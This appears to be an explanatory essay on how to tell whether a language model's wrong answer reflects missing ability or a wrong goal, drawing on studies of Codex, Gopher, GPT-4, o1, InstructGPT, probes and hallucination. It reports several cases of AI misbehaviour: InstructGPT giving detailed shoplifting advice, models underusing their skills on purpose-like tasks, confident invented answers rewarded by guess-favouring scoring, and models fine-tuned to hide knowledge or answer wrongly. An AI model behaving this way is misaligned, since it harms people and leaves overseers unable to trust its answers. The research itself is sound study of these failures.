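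Shah and colleagues' definition doesn't fit either outcome well. If the error is a bug, the network can usually name the animal once the picture moves a little, so it has the ability, but no other task explains the error. The failure is then neither a lack of ability nor a wrong goal. If the error comes from a feature, the network does well at a rival task, but it is doubtful that brief tuning could get it to name the panda despite the attack. The usual remedy is adversarial training, which uses altered pictures throughout training. This takes a great deal of computing power, so it isn't a quick adjustment, and it lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. Unless a quicker method works, the definition makes this a failure of capability because the network can't easily learn to resist the attack, not because it contains no optimiser.

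## What goal, if any, does a pretrained language model have?

Most text could continue in many reasonable ways, unlike a photograph of a panda, which has a correct label. Whether a pretrained language model has continued a text well depends on the standard applied, and people who write about these models use at least three.

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given the tokens w<sub>1</sub> to w<sub>n</sub>, the model returns a probability for every token that could come next, P(w<sub>n+1</sub> | w<sub>1</sub>…w<sub>n</sub>). Its loss at each step is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A looser standard is that the model should continue the text as its implied author would, meaning the sort of person who seems to have written it so far. Users mostly want the model to do what they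 asked.

Suppose a programmer pastes three functions into a pretrained language model's prompt, each with a small counting error, then asks for a fourth. The model writes one with a similar error.

| Standard | Verdict on the faulty function |
|---|---|
| Predict the next token | Success, if files like this usually go on with more errors |
| Continue as the implied author would | Success, since a careless programmer would write it |
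| Do what the user asked | Failure, since the user wants code that works |

The verdict in the top row needs a qualification. Training scores probabilities against text that already exists, and when a user asks for new code, there is no real next token to compare with. What training favours is a certain spread of probability. Say that 30% of files that begin like this one go on with an error, and that a single token makes the difference. If the model gives the faulty token a probability of p, its expected loss is

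−0.3 log p − 0.7 log(1 − p)

This is lowest when p = 0.3. A perfect predictor that sampled from these probabilities would write the error 30% of the time, no matter how well it could program.

Developers can also change the output without changing the network's predictions. They often sample text at a low "temperature", which makes likely tokens more likely. At a temperature of 0.2, the sampling program raises each probability to the fifth power and rescales the results. The 30% in this example would fall to about 1.4%, and the same network would write working code nearly every time.

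### Codex and other people's bugs

Chen and colleagues doubted that Codex had intentions, but they thought it was better described as "trying" to continue the prompt than as trying to help. If that description is right, Codex should follow confused code with confused code and insecure code with insecure code, even when it can write better code.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* tested Codex on 158 programming problems, each with a written description and a set of tests. For 30 of the problems, the researchers wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as a count that was off by one or a single wrong character. They then gave Codex each of the 158 problems with no examples, with three correctly solved examples from those 30, or with three examples containing the bugs. Some prompts also included a comment telling Codex to write correct code even if the previous code contained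 bugs.

Codex did worse after the buggy examples. The comment helped a little but did not eliminate the difference. Codex also did worse with no examples than with correct ones, so its ordinary output was below its best.

The gap in performance between good and bad prompts grew with model size. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports that larger models wrote more correct code than smaller ones even after buggy prompts, but their performance after clean prompts improved faster. We would expect this if larger models are better at picking up on an author's carelessness. But part of the growth may occur because a small model that solves few problems under any prompt cannot show a large gap. The stronger evidence is that the gap persisted in models that were clearly able to do better.

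Chen and colleagues also had to show that Codex could tell when the user wanted correct code. They assumed that a little fine-tuning would teach it to detect this instruction. The assumption is reasonable when the instruction is a comment in plain English, but their conclusion that Codex is misaligned depends on it.

Codex may not have failed if it is judged as a predictor. Hubinger tests for objective robustness by considering what the best possible policy for a system's apparent goal would do, and the best possible predictor would also follow buggy code with more buggy code. Codex is therefore close to a clear example of a system that has the ability but not the intended goal, provided that continuing the prompt counts as a goal. The result is dated, since it concerns a 2021 model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on public code, and the paper mentions training on human feedback only as something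 to try later.

### Ten examples that leave a question open

A user can also teach a pretrained model a task by putting examples in the prompt, which is called few-shot prompting. The examples serve as a small training set, although the model's weights don't change. Like any training set, they can be consistent with more than one rule.

Shah and colleagues tested this with Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model. Their prompt described a computer system that evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3 by asking the user for the value of any unknown and then giving the answer. It then gave ten sample dialogues, each with exactly two unknowns. The researchers tested Gopher on expressions with zero to three unknowns. At each point in the dialogue, they measured the probabilities it assigned to asking another question and to giving the answer, averaged over 100 randomly generated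 prompts for each number of unknowns.

Gopher usually asked the right number of questions when an expression had one or three unknowns, but it tended to ask a question even when there were none. For example, when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?", and after the user typed 6, it correctly answered 8. The table compares its behaviour with three rules that fit all ten examples.

| Rule | No unknowns | One | Two | Three |
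|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about each unknown, then answer | 0 questions | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| The same, but always ask at least once | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Always ask two questions | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| What Gopher tended to do | At least 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The tests with one and three unknowns rule out the simplest kind of copying, in which Gopher would have asked two questions every time. It had learned to associate questions with unknowns, and also that a dialogue opens with a question, as all ten examples did.

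Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, with "query the user at least once" as the unintended goal. Gopher could evidently add 6 and 2, since it did so a moment later. Adding an example with no unknowns to the prompt would be the obvious way to check how little tuning it needs to answer straight away. As with the flight-booking assistant, though, a false belief would explain the behaviour just as well as a wrong goal would. A system whose goal was to ask only about unknowns would ask the same question if it mistook "6" for the name of one.

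The prompt as a whole was less ambiguous than its examples, because its opening description said that the expressions could involve "zero or more unknown variables" and that the computer gives the value once it knows all of them. The ten dialogues influenced Gopher more than the sentence they contradicted, much as three buggy functions influenced Codex more than a comment asking for correct code. This may be sensible for a predictor, since an eleventh dialogue will probably begin with a question if the previous ten did. It is harder to say whether asking a question fits the character described in the prompt, because a computer that is excellent at arithmetic should not need to ask for the value of 6.

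### Errors that a perfect predictor would not make

Some errors that come from prediction training are unlike Codex's. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tried to predict language models' errors from the task the models were trained on. They compare this to explaining human back pain by the fact that the spine evolved for walking on four legs. A system that gained all its abilities from predicting internet text should do better when the task is common, when the correct answer is likely text and, to a lesser extent, when the input is likely. This should hold even for tasks with one definite answer, where likelihood ought to be irrelevant.

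They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models, on eleven tasks. GPT-4's results included the following.

| Task | Favourable case | Accuracy | Unfavourable case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a simple cipher | Likely answer | 51% | Unlikely answer | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Likely answer | 97% | Unlikely answer | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Common variant | 42% | Rare variant | 23% |
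| Encode in a simple cipher | Likely input | 21% | Unlikely input | 11% |

The cipher errors are the most revealing. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common online as a shift of 12, though the two are equally hard to decode. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. From a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet," a fluent sentence that starts with the right letter but otherwise has little in common with the message.

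Such an error could arise if the model reads the cipher imperfectly. Suppose the letters seem to fit the true message ten times as well as they fit a rival sentence, but the rival is a hundred times as common in English. A predictor that combines the two kinds of evidence will rate the rival ten times as likely. If the model could apply the shift exactly, the rival would not fit the letters at all, and its frequency would not matter.

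GPT-4 gave a wrong answer because it could not decode well enough, so the error does not show that it had the goal of writing likely sentences and pursued it at the expense of decoding. People who post a coded message with its solution usually post the right solution, so a perfect predictor of internet text would decode nearly all of these messages. The apocalypse sentence is therefore also a failure at prediction. Prediction training explains why GPT-4 gave that particular wrong answer. The Codex result is different, since better prediction would not remove those bugs.

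McCoy and colleagues left out the effects of GPT-4's later training on instructions and preferences. They reasoned that prediction takes up most of training and so probably shapes a model more. A follow-up by the same team, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), examined o1, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems in steps before answering. o1 was much better at rare tasks than the earlier models, but its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

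On many tasks, o1 scored too well for accuracy to show any difference between common and rare versions, so the researchers made some tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter i, o1 was substantially better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. The researchers also counted the tokens o1 used. It scored 100% at forming acronyms from the first letter of each word and 99.9% from the second letter, but it used far more tokens for the second letter, which is the rarer task.

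McCoy and colleagues offered two explanations for the remaining bias. It might enter as the model generates each step, or the model might be biased towards lines of reasoning that lead to plausible answers. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in early 2025, shows a hint of the second. According to *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), it decoded a shift cipher correctly, but only after a long chain of reasoning that repeatedly cast doubt on the answer because the result "does not make sense in English". When asked to encode a message, it worked through the letters correctly but still gave the wrong final text.

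GPT-4's figures are therefore weak evidence of what newer models can decode. The improvement from extra working also fits the view that the original errors were mostly failures of ability. Extra working should help a model that can't yet apply a shift reliably, but there is no obvious reason it would help one that was aiming for likely sentences.

### When training adds a preference for being helpful

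Chat models receive further training that makes doing what the user asks part of the training objective. An early example was InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by fine-tuning the pretrained model GPT-3 on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. OpenAI asked both models how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 continued with more questions, including "How can I get away with murder?", which is a plausible next line in a list of questions but doesn't answer the one asked. InstructGPT answered in detail, with advice on unwatched corners of the shop and on switching bar codes.

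Shah and colleagues list this only as a possible case of goal misgeneralization. They suspect that the fine-tuning contained few harmful questions. On harmless questions, "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless it would do harm" lead to the same behaviour, so training could have produced either goal. The failure would then be like the one in CoinRun, where the feedback was correct but did not cover the situations in which the possible goals lead to different behaviour.

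However, OpenAI had told the people who compared answers during training to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, so they might well have preferred the detailed answer. In that case, InstructGPT learned what the feedback rewarded, but the feedback was wrong, which is reward misspecification. One of InstructGPT's developers told Shah and colleagues that the rewards for such answers were probably noisy, with some people preferring the harmful answer and others not. Shah's team therefore left open whether this was reward misspecification.

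Most of the doubtful cases so far depend on what counts as a goal. The doubt about InstructGPT is instead about how people scored answers to harmful questions, which somebody could in principle look up. Nobody seriously suggests that the model lacked an ability. So even when a model is trained on rewards, its behaviour in use doesn't reveal whether its goal came from bad feedback or from good but incomplete feedback.

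More recently, *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) tested 18 chat models on 230 requests for advice, looking for replies that offer comfort in place of help. In a typical request, a frightened user who has just lost their job and has two months of savings asks what to do first. A useful reply might tell them to file for unemployment benefits that day, while what the study calls a displaced reply tells them to take their time and talk to friends. Raters scored each reply by ignoring its purely supportive sentences and judging whether the rest answered the question.

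On the 130 requests designed to invite this failure, the failure rate ranged from 0.0% for the best model to 37.7% for the worst. Models that people rate highly in blind comparisons generally failed less often (a correlation of −0.706 across 15 models). Ariel and Laban wrote the scenarios and did most of the scoring, but independent raters who checked 191 of the replies largely agreed with them.

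Their comparison of training stages is most relevant to pretrained models. They tested matching versions of OLMo-2, an open model, on requests that combined distress with a practical constraint. After supervised fine-tuning on example answers, 52.3% of replies were displaced. This fell to 13.8% after a further stage called direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. A model that has only learned to imitate can write a soothing reply because soothing replies often follow frightened messages. Preference training seems to make the model give more weight to the user's stated goal.

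Weaker models may have made the original error because they didn't know what to advise, which would explain its link with general ability. But lack of ability probably doesn't explain the opposite error, unsolicited problem-solving, which the study measured using requests from people who wanted only sympathy. Models that can give detailed advice can presumably also write a few kind sentences. Yet this error reached 41.9% in one model and was common even in some models that almost never made the original error. These models either misjudge what the user wants or lean towards solving problems regardless, and the scores don't show which.

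Ariel and Laban distinguish their finding from goal misgeneralization because the failure they describe doesn't require a distribution shift. Surface features of a request, such as expressions of fear, are enough to trigger the wrong kind of answer in ordinary conversations.

### Goals that belong to a character

One can accept all these results and still deny that the model itself has any of these goals. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer Janus proposed thinking of a pretrained model as a simulator, similar to the laws of physics, which govern people with opposing goals without having goals themselves. The same model can continue speeches for and against a policy, or write a villain's plan and then the villain's downfall. On this view, the goals belong to the characters, which appear and disappear as the text changes.

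Janus also argued against the alternative view that the model has one constant goal of predicting text. An agent that wanted its predictions to be accurate would have a reason to steer conversations towards text that is easy to predict. In ordinary pretraining, however, the next passage comes from the training data regardless of what the model predicted earlier. Training has therefore never rewarded steering, so there is little reason to expect it. The model predicts accurately at each step, but accurate prediction is probably not an outcome it works towards. In this respect, accurate prediction resembles the wolf classifier's intended goal, which also only specifies the right output for each input.

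In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) developed this view for chatbots built on a pretrained model. A developer gives the model a hidden opening text that describes a conversation with a helpful assistant, and the model plays the assistant by continuing the text. Shanahan et al. compare the model to an improviser rather than an actor with a script, because it doesn't settle on one character in advance. It has a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, and each new line narrows the range.

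Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot agrees to think of an object and answers yes-or-no questions about it. When the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the player has it generate that last reply again, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits, which could not happen if it had chosen one at the start. They note that a chatbot could avoid this by recording its choice in a private monologue. Reasoning models such as o1 produce roughly this kind of hidden reasoning, so the demonstration applies best to the systems of 2023.

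Their account also covers false statements. A model whose training data ends before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup may tell a user that France are the champions. The answer is wrong, but the model has portrayed its character accurately, because a well-informed person in 2018 would have said the same.

This suggests a version of the distinction for pretrained models, in which a model might play the wrong character well or the right character badly. After three buggy functions, Codex played a careless programmer well. GPT-4 played its character badly when it wrote the apocalypse sentence, since hardly anyone who could decode a shift cipher would have written it. "What's 6?" could be a poor portrayal of a clever computer or a good portrayal of a rigid form-filling program.

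The collapse argument is a problem for this version too, because an observer can invent a character to fit any output, even a cryptographer obsessed with the apocalypse. But characters are easier to pin down than reward functions, because the model learned them from a particular body of text, in which careless programmers are far more common than apocalyptic cryptographers. An observer who must weight characters by how often they appear in the training data can't explain away every mistake. This weighting would not give a sharp boundary, and it becomes less useful once later training has made some characters much more likely than they were in the original text.

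Critics of the simulator picture object that predicting an author can require abilities the author lacked. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, gives the example of a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers and then the two primes. The page's author could start with the primes and multiply them, but a model reading from left to right has to factor the product, which is far harder. "Continue as the author would" therefore describes the text the model should produce, but not the skill it needs. If the model failed to factor the product, the failure would reflect its own lack of ability and would not be evidence about the character it was simulating.

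Shanahan and colleagues hold that the underlying simulator has no goals, and that it is "role-play all the way down". But they concede that if a chatbot can send emails or otherwise affect the world, the difference between playing someone who acts for themselves and really doing so starts to look moot. For example, a person can lose money to a chatbot that is only playing a swindler.

Philosophers have since objected that the role-play view is really several views. Dung and Thormann (2026) describe a "zoo" of positions that contrast role-play with genuine action, and ask what evidence could decide between the two. Most people would agree that a chatbot describing its stage fright is playing a part, but it is less clear what a chatbot would have to do to convince them that it wasn't. *Fictionalism about Personas* argues that taking talk of simulation literally also raises difficult questions,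 and proposes treating the assistant as a fictional character that the model generates. On that account, the assistant's goals explain a chatbot's replies in the way that Hamlet's goals explain his lines, even if nothing in the system has those goals.

### Goals as the best explanation of behaviour

Interpretationists attribute goals more readily. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) explains their view that a system has beliefs and desires if supposing that it does explains its overall pattern of behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald stress that the system does not need to be conscious or to have an inner part that corresponds to each belief or desire. They became interested in the view because language models can invent a name for a new thing and go on to use it, which is hard to explain if a model only passes on other people's words,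 as a photocopier does.

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman use this approach to argue that chat models have goals, and not only in a manner of speaking. They compare desires to tectonic plates. Geologists accept that plates exist because plates are part of the best theory of the geological data. By the same reasoning, desires exist if they are part of the best theory of behaviour.

The approach gives different results for different models. If Codex wanted to write working code, buggy examples in the prompt should have made little difference, since it could write better code. The theory that it continues the prompt explains its behaviour better because it predicts the effect of those examples. For a chat model after preference training, the better theory can be that it wants to help the user. For OLMo-2, assuming that the model wants to advance the user's stated goal would have been wrong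 on about half of the mixed requests after supervised fine-tuning, and on about one in seven after preference training.

One in seven is still a lot, and Goldstein has been more cautious in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, written with Ben Levinstein. They ask whether a chatbot's outputs are stable enough for us to explain them as attempts to promote some goal, and they think the data are inconclusive. A person who wants to pass an exam still wants to pass it when someone rephrases the question, but it is unclear how far the same holds for a chatbot.

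*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) rejects the attribution altogether. It argues that words have literal meaning only if the speaker has certain kinds of intentions, and that language models cannot plausibly have them. An interpretationist can reply that having an intention is just behaving in ways that the intention explains. The two sides could agree on every output of a chatbot and still disagree about what an intention is, so no experiment on a chatbot would settle the dispute.

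Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem raises a different problem. Suppose a chatbot comforts a frightened user but leaves out the practical steps. Perhaps it wants to help and wrongly believes that comfort is what the user needs, or perhaps it wants to comfort people. The best theory of its behaviour might have to include one of these explanations rather than the other, and the theorem shows that we can't always choose between them by how well they fit the behaviour or how simple they are. A psychologist may see this as a small gap in an otherwise good theory, but someone trying to separate failures of ability from failures of objective needs to know which explanation is right.

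The role-play and interpretationist views conflict less than they seem to. If a chatbot plays the same character in nearly every conversation, attributing goals to the character or to the chatbot leads to almost the same predictions about its behaviour. The two views differ for a pretrained model, which can play a careless programmer in one prompt and a careful one in the next. Some defenders of the simulator view therefore suggest looking at how goals vary across prompts, since a simulator should produce many characters with independent goals, while an agent should show a single coherent goal. By that test, a pretrained model has no goal of its own beyond the prediction that training built into it, and a chat model could have one to the extent that its goal stays the same when the prompt changes.

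## How can one tell whether a language model could not answer correctly or merely did not?

A language model that answers a question wrongly may lack the knowledge or skill to answer correctly, or it may have both and still write something else. Researchers can test for the ability by rewording the prompt, sampling many answers or fine-tuning the model briefly. They can also train a small classifier, called a probe, to extract information from the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). Any of these methods can reveal an ability that an ordinary answer didn't show, but failing to find an ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it.

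In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's actual use of it. A fluent speaker who stumbles over a sentence still knows the language. One could excuse any mistake a model makes in the same way. The excuse becomes testable when a researcher names the obstacle that supposedly prevented the right answer, removes it and checks whether the model then answers correctly.

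### Rewording the prompt

Harding and Sharadin point out that solved examples in a prompt get a model to attempt the intended task, while asking for step-by-step reasoning makes an attempt more likely to succeed. If a few examples are enough to correct the answers, the model probably had the skill and had misread the task. If only step-by-step reasoning corrects them, the model can do the task but needs to work through it in steps.

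The wording of a prompt can make it hard to tell whether a model could not answer correctly or merely did not. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Models receive tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE", so counting letters is harder for them than it looks, and the prompt asked for just the number, which left no room for working. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D. Kalai and colleagues conclude that V3 is simply a worse model for this task. But R1 had different training, so its success doesn't show what V3 would have answered if the prompt had let it spell out the word.

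A prompt can also make a model give the right answer without using the skill being tested. In an example from Harding and Sharadin, a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The reply is correct, but the model hasn't added the numbers. Changing 23 to 24 would reveal this, because the model would still reply 57.

Even if every prompt tried so far has failed, another might work. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that the same test conditions can hold back one system more than another. Harding and Sharadin apply this to language models and recommend comparing models using the prompts that suit each one best, instead of giving them all the same prompt.

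### Sampling many answers

Since language models usually sample their words, a second attempt may succeed where the first failed. A right answer among many attempts shows that the model can produce it, but it could be a lucky guess. A program that picked dates at random would have a 94% chance of naming a particular person's birthday at least once in 1,000 guesses. The right answer counts as knowledge only if it appears more often than guessing would explain, or if the model can pick it out from among its attempts.

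A model's failure is harder to interpret when the right answer never appears. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 factual questions to Llama, Mistral and Gemma, three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They chose questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors because these are hard to guess and have one clear answer. For each question, they collected one answer generated by always choosing the most likely next token and 1,000 sampled at random, then had another language model grade them. On 56% of the questions, every answer was wrong.

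Sampling measures only how likely a model is to write an answer, so it doesn't show that the models lacked these facts. A model might store a fact that has almost no influence on what it writes.

### Fine-tuning

Brief fine-tuning meant to reveal an ability can instead teach it. For isolated facts, researchers can rule this out by training on some facts and testing on others, because training a model to state some people's birthdays can't teach it anyone else's. This safeguard is much weaker for skills, because a model trained on some sums may learn to do others.

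A failure after fine-tuning is also ambiguous, because the training may have damaged the model's ability to answer correctly. Gekhman and colleagues cite earlier evidence that fine-tuning a model on new facts can make it give false answers about facts it knew before.

Fine-tuning a model specifically to report what it knows creates a further problem. The model may instead learn to predict its evaluator's judgements, even if these are all correct in training, just as the model in the earlier example learned to predict an engineer's verdicts on code. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every system that maximizes the training score under all conditions will predict the evaluator's judgements. A fine-tuned model that repeats an expert's error may therefore still be able to answer correctly.

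### Reading the activations

A probe doesn't depend on what the model writes. To compare a probe's output with the model's ordinary outputs, Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. They pair each right answer to a question with each wrong one and measure the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. The score can be the probability that the model writes the answer, the probability that it replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct, or the output of a probe.

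The table gives Gemma's scores for the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it true | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
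| BMW engines | No | ≈0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈0 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Across all the questions, the probe's knowledge scores averaged 40% higher, in relative terms, than those of the best output-based method. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. When the model had never produced the right answer, Gekhman and colleagues added it to the list. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked this added answer above every wrong one.

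The researchers trained the probe on other questions, so it couldn't have learned from them who makes the B58. That information must have come from Gemma. But the probe gave even the best candidate, "Volvo Buses", a score below one half, which indicates low confidence. It also had to be shown the answer first, so this tests recognition rather than recall.

The models could make little use of this knowledge. When the researchers let the probe choose among the sampled answers, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. When they also added the missing right answers by hand, it reached 32.0%. Gekhman and colleagues compare the models' difficulty to having a word on the tip of your tongue. Such a failure to retrieve an answer gives no reason to think that Gemma was pursuing a different goal when it answered "BMW", so ruling out ignorance is not enough to establish a wrong goal.

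### Models that researchers train to be wrong

The case for a wrong goal is stronger when researchers know what rule a model is following. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 tasks, producing 96 fine-tuned models. The models were trained to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make a particular mistake when it mentioned Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a total whose first digit is one too high. When asked whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere, he says yes if it lies east of Greenwich.

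The researchers trained probes only on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. They measured how often a probe scored a true statement above a false one, so guessing would get 0.5. A probe trained to follow Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained on the correct answers to Alice's questions scored 0.87 on her hard ones. The best probe trained on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, about three-quarters of the way from 0.53 to 0.87. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, the best method closed 89% of the gap.

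Like Codex when its prompt contains buggy examples, these models answer wrongly because of something in the prompt, although they could answer correctly. Mallen and colleagues suggest that a probe trained on code whose safety is known might detect vulnerabilities that a model writes when its prompt resembles poor code. If it did, that would be good evidence that the model could tell safe code from unsafe code.

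However, probes are classifiers too, and they have the same problem as the wolf classifier. On Alice's questions, the model's output nearly always matches the true answer, so a probe could learn to track either. Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, but some probes on later layers tracked the output. Someone who probed only a late layer might conclude that the model represented Bob's answers as true. Mallen and colleagues also found that probes with random weights could do reasonably well, so a good score needs to be compared with that baseline.

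Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, tested methods for uncovering hidden knowledge on a model trained to describe a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt. Both prompting and reading the model's internals recovered it. The researchers knew the word, so they could tell whether a method had failed, whereas with ordinary models nobody knows what there is to find. But they created the concealment by fine-tuning, and knowledge that a model fails to express for other reasons may be harder to recover.

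### Information the model may not use

A probe can find information that the model does not use to produce its answer. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* shows both the promise of probes and this weakness. In it, a language model moved through a grid towards a goal square. The researchers used a probe to reconstruct the map of the grid from the model's activations, then worked out the best moves on that map. On average, 57.9% of the model's bad moves would have been good if the reconstructed map had been accurate.

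This suggests that the model often had the right goal but a mistaken belief about where things were. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out drawing that conclusion from behaviour alone, so the map provides evidence that behaviour alone cannot. But the model's moves overall fit the reconstructed map slightly less well than the real grid, with about 87% optimal on the real grid and 82.5% on the reconstructed one. Some bad moves will also be optimal on an inaccurate map by chance.

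The researchers then altered the activations to see whether the moves would change. Altering a single layer at the positions where the probe read the map had no effect. The moves changed only when they altered all the layers at once, at either the tokens describing the grid or the token just before the action. The map that the probe read may therefore be a by-product of processing that the model doesn't use in that form.

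A powerful enough probe could also solve the problem itself. To check, the researchers trained probes of three sizes to predict the model's next ten moves. If the probes had been computing the route themselves, the largest should have done best, but the middle-sized one did better after the model had finished reasoning.

### Having an ability and not using it fully

Models can also fall short on a task after showing that they have the skills for it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured this directly. They gave eight models tasks with simulated blocks, such as building the tallest possible tower from two of them. The models could measure each block as often as they liked, but the readings were noisy. The researchers also tested the component skills separately, for example by asking a model only to estimate one block's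 height. From these results, they simulated how well the model would do on the whole task if it used its skills fully. Goal-directedness is then

(R − R<sub>0</sub>) / (R* − R<sub>0</sub>)

where R is the model's average score, R<sub>0</sub> is the score from acting at random and R* is the simulated score. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, a model builds towers of 17 cm, and its measured skills should get it to 18 cm. Its goal-directedness is 2/3. A clumsy model can still score 1 if it does as well as its limited skills allow.

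Most of the models scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when the measurement was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. The best models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, came close to using their skills fully. All eight models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

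Everitt and colleagues tested whether the models were simply struggling with long conversations. They led the Gemini models through the component tasks one after another in a single conversation, and the models generally did better than they did on the full task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" also helped, but it still performed far below what its skills allowed.

The models evidently could have done better, but the score doesn't show why they didn't. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained them to keep replies short or finish promptly, which would conflict with careful measurement. The method also depends on models making a full effort on the small tasks. If a model was equally careless on those, the method would underestimate its skill and overestimate its goal-directedness.

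### Fluent answers that are false

A language model that lacks a fact may produce a precise, plausible but false answer, which researchers call a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only "if you know". In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

Part of the explanation is plain ignorance. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it hasn't seen. Kalai and colleagues estimate how common such gaps are from s, the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the data. If many birthdays appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. For a model trained on N examples, where each question has 364 possible wrong dates, they prove that with at least 99% probability

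error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here δ measures one kind of miscalibration, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and how often things are true. Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If s is 20% and N is 100 million, the error rate is at least 18% minus δ. The theorem assumes that all the training data are true, so the errors don't come from copying false statements.

A pretrained model makes these errors because it learns to match text in which people usually state a date. The errors are failures of ability in the sense that, unlike Codex's bugs, they would disappear if the model knew enough to predict the text perfectly.

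But the user also asked the model to answer only if it knew. To follow that instruction, the model needs a different ability, that of recognising when it lacks the answer. An invented date can therefore have several explanations.

| What the tests find | Verdict on the invented date |
|---|---|
| The model can produce or recognise the right date | Not simple ignorance, though retrieval may have failed |
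| It doesn't know the date, but can tell that it doesn't | Ignorance of the date, and a guess it could have avoided |
| It doesn't know the date and can't tell that it doesn't | Ignorance of both |

Some false statements belong in the first row. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, collected questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer followed by a false explanation. When asked about their mistakes separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of them and GPT-4 identified 87%. Much of the false explanation therefore did not come from ignorance, though the first answer may have. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models committed themselves to the first answer and then justified it.

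A wrong goal is most plausible in the second row, where the model could have said "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that developers teach models to guess by trying to do well on tests that give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. On such a test, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined are marked this way. If developers train for such scores, the training rewards guessing, so the fault is reward misspecification rather than goal misgeneralization.

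The argument proves that guessing raises the expected score under this marking, but not that the marking caused any particular invented birthday. Some suggestive evidence about later training comes from GPT-4, whose confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining but did so less closely after reinforcement learning.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose would also help with diagnosis. The prompt would state that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points and that "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing would raise the expected score only if the model's confidence is above t. At t = 0.5 a mistake loses 1 point, and the model that is 30% sure would now lose 0.4 points on average by guessing. If it starts to decline mainly the questions it would have got wrong, it could already distinguish them from the others, and its earlier guesses were avoidable. If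 it declines questions regardless of whether it would have got them right, it has followed the instruction but can't distinguish the two kinds. If it keeps guessing, it may be unable to assess its confidence or may be ignoring the penalty, and a probe for uncertainty could help to decide which.

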